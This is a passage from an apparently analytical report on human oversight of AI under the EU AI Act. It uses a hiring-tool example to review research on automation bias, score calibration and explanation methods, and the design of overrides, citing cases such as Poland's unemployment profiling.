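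These figures show how far a credible system can mislead specialists. They don't measure how often this happens in clinics, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

### Trials with language models

The same problem appears with chatbots. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which physicians diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, all 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions with serious mistakes inserted by the researchers. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and the group with the flawed advice did significantly worse.

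Both groups had a chatbot, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from good advice helping one group, rather than from bad advice leading the other to give up correct answers.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin diseases and recorded their answers. They then showed the physicians a language model's answers, with sources, and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

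In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, and the physician deferred to the model in 17 of them. Physicians who thought at least one source supported the wrong answer abandoned their own in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already inclined to believe the model may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, a list of references doesn't protect against over-reliance, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations in general don't consistently reduce it either.

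### Studies that found little or no bias

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four studies without such evidence tested experts on tasks from their own work. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. The survey suggests that much of the bias in such studies may come from participants who have no reason to check the AI's output.

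Motivation can't be the whole explanation, though, since the knee and mammogram studies also tested specialists on familiar images.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general tendency to defer to algorithms in public-sector decisions. They also examined selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype they already hold. If our recruiter did this, her average reliance on the tool could seem appropriate even if she accepted low scores mainly for applicants with foreign names. A vendor that tests for automation bias should therefore break down the results by applicant group.

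The closest evidence to our example is *Check the box!*, an experiment on AI-based preselection of job applicants. The quality of people's decisions was affected by how thoroughly they verified the AI's output, and the researchers concluded that both the technology and the organisation around it matter. They call their test of countermeasures a first exploration.

### Warnings and training

The easiest countermeasure is to tell people that the system makes mistakes and that they may follow it too readily. Expecting mistakes should lead them to check its output more.

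Before the test, Wang and colleagues told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, showed them examples of right and wrong diagnoses, and warned them not to depend on it when its confidence was low. A colour-coded confidence level appeared beside each diagnosis. The AI still misled clinicians most often in a range where its confidence was only 25%. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them, although they knew it made mistakes.

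This is a problem for point (b), which aims to keep overseers aware of automation bias. The clinicians knew about the danger in general but did not see it in themselves, so a recruiter who ticks a box saying "I understand the risk of automation bias" may be sincere and still be just as likely to over-rely on the system.

Neither the knee study nor Qazi's trial had a group without the warning or the course, so they show that the bias persists despite such measures, but not whether the measures reduce it. Knowledge of the task may protect people better. In the knee study, wrong advice misled specialists on an average of 1.6 of the 200 scans and doctors from outside the specialty on 4.5. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that radiological training had a strong protective effect, though the study included only 20 residents. The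 supermarket chain might gain more by choosing a recruiter who knows warehouse work than by sending its current one on a course about cognitive biases.

Warnings about a particular output have better evidence behind them than general warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

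The effect could be small or substantial, and the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The effect would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of the recommendations are wrong. The vendor would have to pay for three more models, and the recruiter might over-rely on the light as a second automated signal. The light would still be green if all four models undervalued Polish diplomas.

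### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The best-known version hides the AI's recommendation until the person has recorded a decision. Our recruiter would mark an application "invite" or "reject" before seeing the score. She would have to read the application, and she would see any disagreement between her decision and the score.

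This is one of the few measures that researchers have tested with people, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists it among those that reduce over-reliance. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* examined earlier reviews and found that they mostly recommend countermeasures without assessing whether these work. It mentions an experiment on forcing functions as an example of the primary research the reviews leave out.

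The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions seems to matter less for overall accuracy. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Committing to an answer early doesn't make people immune to automation bias either. All of Chanda's physicians answered before seeing the model's advice, but when the model wrongly disagreed with a correct answer, they still abandoned it about a third of the time. A comparison with the knee study shows that they also ignored a lot of useful advice.

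| | Wang and colleagues: advice shown with the scan | Chanda and colleagues: advice shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, person right alone: share who ended up wrong | 24% | 35% |
| AI right, person wrong alone: share who ended up right | 97% | 64% |

The two studies differ in their tasks, AI systems and participants, so the table can't isolate the effect of the order of the steps. But the 64% suggests that people may defend an answer once they have written it down. A recruiter who has wrongly rejected an applicant may then stand by that decision, even though the tool scored the applicant correctly.

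At three minutes per application, 1,000 first judgements take 50 hours, which removes most of the reason for buying a ranking tool. A vendor could instead hide the score for a random tenth of the applications. This would take five hours and keep the recruiter in practice, but it would protect only the applicants in that tenth.

### Forced pauses

A forced pause locks the "reject" button for, say, ten seconds after an application opens, and is meant to stop people from deciding out of habit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses slow, deliberate thinking as a possible remedy for the mental shortcuts behind automation bias, but that is not evidence that a locked button produces such thinking.

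The knee study gives a reason to try it. With the AI's help, doctors from outside the specialty cut their average reading time from 16.1 to 8.9 seconds, but the AI also misled them most often. The specialists hardly sped up. Haste may have caused some of the errors, or the less experienced doctors may have been both quicker to agree and less able to spot a mistake. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that the effect of time pressure on automation bias seems to vary with the task, so research on time pressure doesn't settle which explanation is right.

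A ten-second delay on each of 1,000 applications adds up to almost three hours, and a recruiter can spend all of it looking at her phone. A vendor that wants to slow her down would do better to give her a task for that time, such as marking the line in the application that justifies the rejection.

### Showing advice only on request, or withholding it

If people have to ask for the AI's opinion, they may form their own first and consult the AI only when they are unsure. Qazi's trial suggests the benefit may be limited. Consultation was voluntary, but most physicians asked anyway, and the bad advice still did harm.

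The idea is also hard to apply to a ranking tool. A sorted list is advice, so the vendor would have to show the applications in random order until the recruiter asked for the ranking. She would ask right away, since the ranking is what the chain paid for. If she didn't, she would avoid the tool's errors but also lose its help. In the knee study, correct advice fixed more than six diagnoses for every one that wrong advice made incorrect.

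Wang and colleagues proposed a more selective version, in which the system withholds the recommendations most likely to mislead. They used their test results to identify the range of AI output in which advice was more likely to mislead than to correct a mistake, which covered 16 of the 200 scans. They estimated that withholding advice on those 16 would have reduced cases of misleading from 132 to 77 (41.7%) and total mistakes by 8.6%, while reducing corrections by only 3.2%.

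The researchers tested this rule using each clinician's unaided answer instead of having anyone read the scans under it. They also tested it on the same readings they had used to devise it, which tends to make a result look better than it is. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding predictions helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but showing all of them was preferable when the AI was better. A vendor therefore needs to know how well recruiters judge the same applications unaided before choosing a rule.

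### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to look for their own evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability and other factors, but a vendor can't infer from this how much a box asking users for their reasons would reduce the bias.

Many interfaces ask for a reason only when the user overrides the system. This makes agreeing easier, which is tempting for a recruiter with 200 applications waiting. Her employer can add to the pressure to agree if it questions her about every override and never about an approval. A fairer design would ask her to briefly explain a random selection of her decisions, whether or not she agreed with the tool. At one minute each, 50 explanations would take less than an hour.

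Accountability can also produce defensive decisions. If managers blame the recruiter for bad hires and never hear about good applicants she turned down, she will protect herself by rejecting anyone the tool has scored low.

### Planted errors

Planted errors can help against inattention, but they are less well tested against deference to advice. They would work differently there, because the recruiter has to see that the tool can give confident advice that is wrong, and then learn whether she caught the error.

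The mammogram experiment suggests that the timing of errors matters. Dratsch and colleagues used ten correct suggestions to build trust before introducing wrong ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise observes that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they behave later. A new recruiter who sees no mistakes in the first week may come to trust the system in the same way. The vendor could therefore put several wrong scores among the first 50 practice applications, and fewer later.

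Planting errors also makes it possible to give a recruiter feedback on her own mistakes, such as "You accepted six of the ten wrong scores we planted last month." A warning can't provide this, and the clinicians in the knee study could believe that only other people were misled.

Each planted application takes as long to read as a real one, so 20 of them add an hour of reading. If there are too many, the recruiter may conclude that the tool is worse than it is and start to overrule correct scores. The vendor should report to her both the wrong scores she accepted and the correct ones she rejected.

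### Awareness as a legal standard

Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They consider awareness a weak requirement. Some useful measures, such as a lighter workload, reduce the bias without raising awareness of it. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat point (b) as a duty to print a notice.

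The duty is also hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind, and an authority would need evidence that a recruiter lacked it. Courts do establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, but a single bad decision is weak evidence of bias. An authority would need to examine many decisions and know what the right ones were. In hiring, the vendor, the chain and a court may disagree about that. Repeating the decisions as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect authorities to rely on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight, including what overseers were told and the time stamps of their decisions. A signed awareness form would be weak evidence of awareness if the log showed 400 approvals at four seconds each.

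Many causes of automation bias are outside the provider's control, including tiredness, workload, training, the social environment and whether anyone holds the overseer to account. The deployer controls most of these, yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and authority" it requires should be read together with Article 14(4)(b), so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. This is plausible, because training that ignored the one bias the Act names would hardly be adequate.

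The Act's focus on automation bias could lead providers to overcorrect. It doesn't mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A vendor could try to satisfy point (b) by making recruiters suspicious of every score. The resulting mistakes would harm the chain and the applicants whom the tool had judged correctly.

Complying with Articles 14 and 26 may not protect the chain under data protection law either. In its *SCHUFA* judgment on credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision was based decisively on the automated score, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the overseer knew about automation bias. If our recruiter nearly always follows the ranking, the chain may have to meet the stricter rules for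 automated decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14's requirement of effective oversight means nothing if nobody checks whether the measures work. They reject the objection that providers can't guarantee what happens in another person's mind, though the word "enabled" in Article 14(4) gives that objection some support.

A vendor cannot answer for an individual recruiter's state of mind, or for a manager who gives her 3,000 applications. But before the sale it can test how recruiters typically respond to its screen, by giving a group of them some wrong scores and counting how many they accept. If most of them accepted most of the wrong scores despite an on-screen warning, the vendor would struggle to argue that the warning had enabled them to do anything. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that such testing could be the gold standard, though they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies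 will require it for every high-risk system, because of the cost. They propose that the harmonised standards at least refer to the current state of research, so that a provider could not keep using a warning after experiments had shown that it doesn't work.

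## What helps an overseer interpret an output correctly?

A recruiter who guards against automation bias can still misread the ranking tool's output. Article 14(4)(c), on interpreting the output correctly, addresses that risk.

Suppose an overseer sees that a tool has given a forklift driver a score of 82. She may want to know what the 82 measures, how certain the score is, and why he got it. The vendor has to answer each question separately, because she can't tell from a list of reasons whether 82 is a probability, or from a well-tested probability whether a foreign diploma lowered the score.

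### What does the score measure?

The same number could mean at least three things.

| What 82 could be | What it would mean | A mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| A rank | He scored higher than 82% of the applicants for this vacancy | Inviting him although the whole field is weak |
| A probability | About 82 of every 100 applicants with this score prove suitable | Forgetting to ask what counted as "suitable" |
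| A similarity | His application closely resembles those of people the chain hired before | Rejecting good applicants with unusual careers |

A percentile rank depends on who else applied. If 100 people apply and only ten hold the forklift licence that the job requires, a tool that ranks them sensibly will put those ten at the top, so an applicant who scores 82 is in about 18th place and has no licence. He could score 60 next month with the same application if the competition were stronger, whereas a probability shouldn't change for that reason. A similarity score has no natural unit, so a score of 82 doesn't mean that an applicant is twice as good as one who scores 41.

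Even when a score is a genuine probability, the overseer needs to know which outcome it refers to. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for doctors, tells them to ask what a model predicted and how its developers defined the label, meaning the outcome the model learned to predict. In hiring, the label could be that a panel of recruiters liked the application, that the chain hired the person, or that the person was still there after six months. If our vendor trained the tool on the panel's opinions, a score of 82 doesn't directly measure how well an applicant drives a forklift.

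The vendor can prevent most of these mistakes with one line beside the score: "Our panel would have invited about 82 of 100 applicants with this score." The vendor should also test whether small differences in score are meaningful. If saving the same application in another file format moves the score by three points, the recruiter has no reason to prefer an 82 to an 80, and the screen should show broad bands instead of exact scores.

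### How sure is the tool?

A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of 100 applicants it scores at 0.8, about 80 should prove suitable. To test this, the vendor groups applicants by score and counts how many in each group the panel considered suitable. These figures for 1,000 applicants are invented:

| Tool's probability | Applicants | Suitable | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
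| 0.9 | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 195 | 65% |
| 0.3 | 500 | 150 | 30% |

The tool is overconfident about the applicants it scores highest. A common summary measure, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights them by the size of each group. Here it is (200 × 12 + 300 × 5 + 500 × 0)/1,000 = 3.9 percentage points. This average is small because half the applicants are in the group with no gap. It understates the error the recruiter mostly faces, because most of the people invited come from the top group, where the tool is off by 12 points.

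Vendors can often correct poorly calibrated confidence scores without rebuilding the model. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each raw score with a probability that fits the test results, while never giving a higher raw score a lower probability. For example, a raw score of 0.9 might become 0.78. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* on an AI that classified product reviews accurately but gave poorly calibrated scores, which they describe as a common problem with neural networks.

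A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. Half of the 1,000 applicants were suitable, so a tool that gave everybody 0.5 would be almost perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank anyone. Calibration can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose that 100 applicants score 0.8. Of these, 80 have domestic diplomas, of whom 62 are suitable, and 20 have foreign diplomas, of whom 18 are suitable. In total, 80 of the 100 are suitable, which matches the score. But the rate is about 78% for domestic diplomas and 90% for foreign ones, so the tool underrates applicants with foreign diplomas.

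The wording on the screen also affects how an overseer interprets a result. "Suitability 5%" and "Reject, confidence 95%" can describe the same result, but a recruiter in a hurry might read the 5% as low confidence, when confidence is actually lowest near 50%. For an applicant unlike most of those in the tests, a single figure suggests too much precision, and a range such as "60 to 90%" would better reflect the uncertainty.

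Doctors seem to worry particularly about AI that is wrong but appears confident. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 people interviewed raised this problem. One surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question the AI. These opinions don't show how often this happens. Displaying low confidence doesn't fully solve the problem, as Wang's knee study showed.

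### Why did the tool give this score?

*Responsible AI in Business* (2026) distinguishes between models that people can understand by their structure and models that need an explanation afterwards. If a tool uses a neural network to read free-text applications, the vendor will normally need to provide an explanation afterwards.

**Feature attributions** divide the score among the pieces of information, or features, that the model used. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, starts with the average score and adds a contribution for each feature:

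score = average + contribution 1 + contribution 2 + …

If the average score is 55, our driver's 82 might consist of 55, plus 20 for his licence, plus 15 for experience, minus 8 for a career break. The software works out each contribution by replacing features with values from other applicants and averaging the resulting changes in the score over many combinations of features.

The recruiter will probably conclude that the applicant would have scored 90 without the career break. That follows only if the model is additive, meaning that each feature adds or subtracts its own amount regardless of the others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart disease model for which this kind of inference fails. Among similar patients, the SHAP values for age rose with age, but when the researchers raised one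 patient's age and kept everything else the same, the predicted risk fell. SHAP values also don't describe the world outside the model, so the minus 8 doesn't show that people with career breaks do worse work.

LIME, another attribution method, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, scores them all and fits a simple formula to the results. Because it alters the copies at random, two runs can produce different reasons for the same score. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates LIME's stability at 1 out of 5 and SHAP's at 4. These ratings are the researchers' judgements of the literature, not measurements.

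**Counterfactuals** describe a small change that would have led to a different result, such as "If he had one more year of experience, the tool would recommend an interview." They are easy to understand and sometimes expose a bad reason. If swapping a Polish diploma for a German one would turn a rejection into an invitation, the recruiter knows what to investigate. But several changes may have the same effect, and if the software shows only the extra year of experience, she won't learn that the diploma mattered.

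People also read more into a counterfactual than it contains. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old who is refused a loan and learns that she would have been approved with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She plans to save the difference over two years. She assumes that the bank's model will treat her the same at 34, and that having more than $14,000 won't count against her. With a complex model, either assumption can be false.

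The researchers therefore propose "explanation cards" that state the conditions under which an explanation holds. In one example, the card tells a loan applicant that the advice to save more remains valid as long as she doesn't open a checking account, that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job might change the result. Providers could generate these cards automatically from text templates. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards reduce misunderstandings, and the one for SHAP may be hard to understand without further explanation because it uses curves and dotted lines.

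**Similar past cases** let the recruiter compare the driver with, for example, the three earlier applicants the software rates as most similar to him. She may see at a glance whether the comparison is sensible. But the software can match people on things that don't matter, such as the layout of their CVs, and relying on past decisions can repeat past prejudice. If the chain rejected all three, she still won't know whether they would have done the job well. Bansal and colleagues say that examples suit images better than text, because with text readers have to work out for themselves how the example relates to what they are reading.

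**Inherently simple models** need no separate explanation. A hiring tool could award 40 points for a licence, five for each year of experience (up to 40), and 20 for being available at weekends. Anyone can recalculate the score and see what the tool ignores. The rule can still be wrong, for instance if experience matters much less than the vendor supposed. And if a neural network extracts the years of experience from the CV, that first step is opaque, and the worst mistakes may occur there.

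A vendor may have to add any of these features itself. Few of the model-building products that Narayanan tested offered visible alerts or explanations.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested simple, visible models in four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. The model used two or eight features, and people either saw its formula or didn't. Every version predicted the same price for each apartment, so any difference between the groups that used the model could only come from how it was presented. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

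People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features. On the two odd apartments, people who saw a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who didn't see one.

The researchers suspected that people overlooked the bathrooms because the formula overloaded them with information. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out the unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Estimating the price before seeing the model also seemed to help. A hiring vendor could help overseers more with a short note such as "This applicant has no work history in the EU" than with a complete list of weights.

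Bansal and colleagues asked whether explanations help people and AI do better together than either does alone. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer or book reviews, or to answer questions from a US law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so nobody could do very well by just copying it. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or passages for the reviews and a short written argument for the law school questions.

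On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. When people saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time. When they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law school questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlights chosen by a person didn't significantly improve results for the reviews either.

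The experiment can't separate the effect of confidence scores from that of the recommendation, because every group that saw a recommendation also saw a confidence score. It does give another reason not to rely on users' preferences. On beer reviews, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with the hand-picked highlights, compared with 57% when it came with only a confidence score, but those who saw the highlights did no better in the task.

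Explanations of an AI's predictions added little to specialists' accuracy in a study described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the software also marked the parts of the image behind the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant.

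Some studies report that explanations help, but their design can make that result likely. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so anything that made participants more likely to agree with the AI would have raised their accuracy, even if it would also have led them to accept bad advice. Bansal and colleagues identified a related problem in earlier research, where the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people were right 65% of the time, the AI 75% and the two together 73%. An explanation could seem helpful in such a study just by persuading people to accept the AI's answer more often.

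The largest summary of such research suggests that this difficulty is general. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them led to losses on decision-making tasks and gains on tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to hurt performance when the AI alone was better than the person, and to help otherwise.

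This doesn't mean that recruiters would do better without a tool, because the comparison is with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, and that may be the AI. But hiring is a decision task, so a vendor whose tool outperforms recruiters can't assume that having a recruiter check its output will improve the results.

### Making a wrong output cheaper to check

These results make more sense if we consider how much time an explanation saves the reader. Agreeing with the tool takes a second, while checking it properly takes three minutes of reading. An explanation shortens that check if it leads straight to the evidence, but not if it only gives reasons to agree.

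Suppose the tool gives a driver 31 points. One screen shows "licence −20, experience −12, languages +3", and the recruiter still has to read the application to check this. Another screen shows "No forklift licence found" and highlights the closest passage, "Staplerschein, 2019". A German recruiter sees immediately that this is a forklift licence and that the tool missed it. If such a check takes ten seconds, she can do 200 in just over half an hour, whereas reading 200 applications would take her ten hours.

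The note about odd apartments fits this pattern because it directed people to the detail that made the model's price implausible. The book reviews in Bansal's experiment fit it too. When the AI was wrong about a review, explaining its answer improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only its confidence, whereas explanations had the opposite effect on the other two tasks. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help. The researchers suggest that participants saw the clear errors and learned to rely on the AI less, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

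None of these experiments measured how much effort checking took, so the pattern is a reasonable starting guess for a designer, not an established rule. A highlighted passage helps an overseer check facts, such as whether a licence exists, but not judgements, such as what a Polish logistics diploma is worth. It also leaves out anything the tool didn't highlight. Evidence that only looks checkable can make matters worse, as the AI's sources seem to have done in Chanda's skin disease study.

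### Does the Act require explainable models?

Researchers disagree about whether the Act requires a model whose workings people can understand or only an output they can interpret. If an interpretable output is enough, our vendor could use a neural network with a clear label and tested probabilities. Otherwise, it might have to switch to something like the points system.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) takes the stricter view that high-risk systems must be designed so that operators can understand how they work without relying on explanations added later. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a strict reading of the Commission's draft, requiring every input to be entirely traceable, would rule out black-box systems for high-risk purposes and might needlessly hold back fields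 such as medicine. They thought the draft of Article 13 left open whether this reading was correct.

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, argued that the proposed Act relied on documentation and human oversight, and neither required explanation techniques nor banned black boxes. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) points out that the Act never explicitly mentions explainability and sets no measurable threshold for transparency.

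A third position is that the duty is indirect. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) suggests that point (c) may in practice require an explanation of each output, because overseers could hardly evaluate a result without one. The argument was based on the draft Act, which required providers to take into account "in particular the characteristics of the system" as well as the available tools. The final text on the European Commission's page mentions only the tools, as an example.

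The final wording supports Panigutti and colleagues, because point (c) is about interpreting the output, not the model. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's capabilities for explaining its output only "where applicable", which seems to allow for lawful systems that have none. But the indirect argument is strong for hiring. A recruiter who sees a score of 31 points without reasons can't tell whether the tool missed a licence or marked down a diploma, which call for different responses. A vendor that gave her no way to tell would find it hard to show that she could interpret the score correctly.

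Assuming that buying a well-known explanation method fulfils the duty would be equally risky. Sovrano and colleagues translated Articles 13 and 14 into a list of properties and scored ten methods against it. SHAP scored highest, at 0.84 out of 1. They used ChatGPT for initial estimates, then changed every one, and they warn that the scores don't prove compliance. Their list for these two articles also leaves out brevity. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the full formula with eight features did worst on several measures, so a faithful explanation of a model can still be too much for the person who has to use it.

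Rejected applicants have a separate right under Article 86 to clear and meaningful explanations from the chain, not the vendor, of the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

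## What makes an override usable?

A recruiter who understands a score but concludes that it is wrong must be able to act on that conclusion. Under Article 14(4)(d), she can decide not to use the ranking tool, or she can disregard, override or reverse its output. Each of these four options needs something different from the software, so a single "Change" button is not enough, and a tool can support three of them well while the fourth doesn't work at all.

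### Four functions with different needs

The recruiter can choose not to use the tool only if she can select applicants without it. She must be able to open the applications for a vacancy in the order they arrived, without scores, and invite people from that list. If the chain's personnel system accepts only applicants who already have a score, she has to use the tool, even if the manual describes it as optional.

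To disregard an output, a recruiter needs a decision field that the tool hasn't already filled in. If the screen opens with "Reject" selected for everyone below 40 points, she must first undo that selection to judge for herself. If she is interrupted and moves on, the rejection stands. When the field starts empty, nothing happens to the applicant until the recruiter decides.

An override has to replace the tool's output wherever the output has an effect. The recruiter needs a user account that lets her do this and the authority that Article 26 requires the chain to give her. Even then, if she changes "reject" to "invite" but the scheduling program reads the score instead of her decision, the applicant never gets an invitation. The vendor should therefore store the output and the decision separately and make every later step depend on the decision. Keeping the original output also lets people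 check afterwards whether the tool or the recruiter was right.

To reverse an output, a person needs a record of what it has already caused. The Act doesn't define "reverse", but a cautious vendor would assume that it covers the output's consequences. A vendor could argue that it only means changing the output back, but then the word would add almost nothing to "override".

### Undoing one rejection

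Suppose the tool gives an experienced forklift driver 31 points on Monday night because it has missed his licence, and the chain has set it to reject low scorers automatically. On Thursday he phones to ask why, and the recruiter finds the mistake. By then, the rejection has had these effects:

| Day | What the rejection set off | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The tool emails him a rejection | A second email explaining the mistake, since nobody can unsend the first |
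| Tuesday | The scheduling program gives his interview slot to someone else | An extra slot |
| Tuesday | The tool marks him "unsuitable" in a database that all branches share | A corrected entry, and a message to every branch that has read the old one |
| Wednesday | Another branch turns him down because of that entry | A fresh decision by that branch |
| Wednesday | The software deletes his CV and certificates | A backup, or a request that he send everything again |
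| Thursday | The vendor's next set of training data lists him as a rejected applicant | A correction before the vendor retrains the tool |

If the recruiter only changes "reject" to "invite", everything in the table stays as it was. If the driver accepted a job elsewhere on Wednesday, no software can restore his chance at this one.

Wilson and colleagues identify a general reason for this difficulty. In a robot's control loop, information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out along a path the designer has planned. A decision system draws on many sources, and nobody routinely expects its result to travel back to each of them. The vendor of a hiring tool therefore has to build a return path. It could number every output and attach that number to each email, deletion and database entry that follows. A "reverse" command could then list the effects, undo those it can and flag the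 rest for the recruiter to handle. Because the vendor can't see inside the other software in the chain, it would also need to provide an interface for sending corrections there, with instructions for connecting it.

Delaying a decision's effects is often easier than undoing them. If the tool held each rejection for three days before sending the email or informing any other system, the recruiter could have cancelled this one on Thursday morning with an ordinary override. Hiding a CV for some weeks before deleting it would also help, if the chain's data protection rules allow it. The drawback of holding rejections is that hundreds of correctly rejected applicants would wait three days longer for an answer.

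A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and here the driver did. The vendor should give applicants an easy way to question a rejection, since applicants know things about themselves that the tool may have missed.

### How Poland's override fell out of use

A technically sound override can go unused if it takes too much time or exposes the user to criticism. One large-scale example is a computer tool that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to profile unemployed people (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska, 2020, *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*). The tool scored the answers to 24 questions and assigned each person to one of three profiles. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which shut them out of most employment programmes.

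Counsellors at the job centres could change the profile, but they had to type a justification into the system. It recorded every change and displayed a warning to remind them of this, and the ministry could check what they had done. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report that counsellors changed only 0.58% of all profiles, and they name the justification and the possible checks as one reason for their reluctance.

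Lack of knowledge can't fully explain the low figure, because 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. Workload probably contributed. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and the average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes. A counsellor who stopped to write a justification would have fallen behind with the other people waiting.

The 0.58% override rate doesn't show how many profiles were wrong, and it misses some of the discretion that counsellors used. They decided how to phrase the questions and which of the standard answers to tick, so they could influence a profile before the software produced it. For instance, the 22 possible answers about obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" instead, while others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile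 regardless of the score. These choices did not necessarily appear in the statistics as overrides. The unemployed person couldn't see which answers the counsellor had ticked and had no right of appeal against the profile.

Our vendor could easily recreate the Polish design. Suppose the chain expects its recruiter to handle 20 applications an hour, which gives her exactly the three minutes she needs to read each one. If she has to type a justification for every override, and typing it takes two minutes, each override puts her two minutes behind schedule. Reasons are still worth collecting because they help the vendor find faults. Picking a reason from a short list, such as "missed a qualification" or "misread a date", would take her a few seconds, and she could add an optional comment.

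Some of what discourages overrides lies outside the software. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. The results are consistent with the recommendation shielding judges from some of the blame when a release goes wrong. Likewise, a recruiter who overrides a tool can no longer point to its recommendation if her decision turns out badly.

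### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

An approval step doesn't always stop people from overriding an AI system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. During the period studied, the tool labelled a case "mandatory" if it scored the risk of a child's removal from home at 18 or more. Staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

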